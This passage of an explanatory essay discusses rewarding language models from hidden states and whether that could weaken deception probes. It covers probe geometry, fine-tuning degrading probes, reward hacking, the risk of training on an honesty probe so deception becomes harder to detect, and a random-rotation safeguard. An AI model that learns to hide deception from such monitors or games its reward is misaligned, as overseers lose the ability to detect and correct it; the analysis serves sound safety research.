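Geometry gives his guess some support. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries and a probe for deception measures one direction of length 1. If training moves the hidden state by 10 along that direction, the probe's score changes by 10, whereas a move of 10 in a random direction typically changes the score by about 10/√4096, or 0.16. Real features aren't arranged at random, and a skill that involves planning or predicting what people believe may share directions with deception. But a reward for neat code should still disturb the probe less than a reward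 for appearing honest.

Capability rewards may still do some damage, since Duan found that even ordinary fine-tuning often weakens existing probes. Refitting the probes recovered most of the loss, so these rewards may give overseers more maintenance without hiding anything from them. Capability and safety also overlap. Nanda counts preventing reward hacking as both, and thinks training against its internal signs might make deception in general harder to detect.

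The opposing argument is that once a laboratory routinely computes rewards from hidden states, it can use the same system to reward almost any property. A developer would only have to replace the novelty bonus, hᵀΣ⁻¹h, with a probe's score, w · h. Staff who had trained on internals for years to improve mathematics might see little reason not to train on an honesty probe too, especially if doing so made the next model look better in tests. A probe's score could also enter training by accident, as written reasoning did when Anthropic mistakenly exposed it to its reward function.

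This argument is a prediction about how institutions will behave, so no experiment on a small model can confirm it. It is somewhat more plausible because the switch would take little engineering. But developers have trained on outputs for years while mostly keeping a rule against training on written reasoning, so routine use of one signal doesn't necessarily make others acceptable.

A laboratory could prevent someone from quietly replacing the novelty bonus with an honesty probe by applying a new random rotation to each group's hidden states before passing them to the code that computes rewards. RepExp's bonus is unchanged by rotation, so it would work as before, but a probe fitted to the original directions would return noise. This would only work if the person couldn't also change the code that applies the rotation. It wouldn't stop the model's features from shifting during training, so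 overseers would still have to check whether their probes worked.
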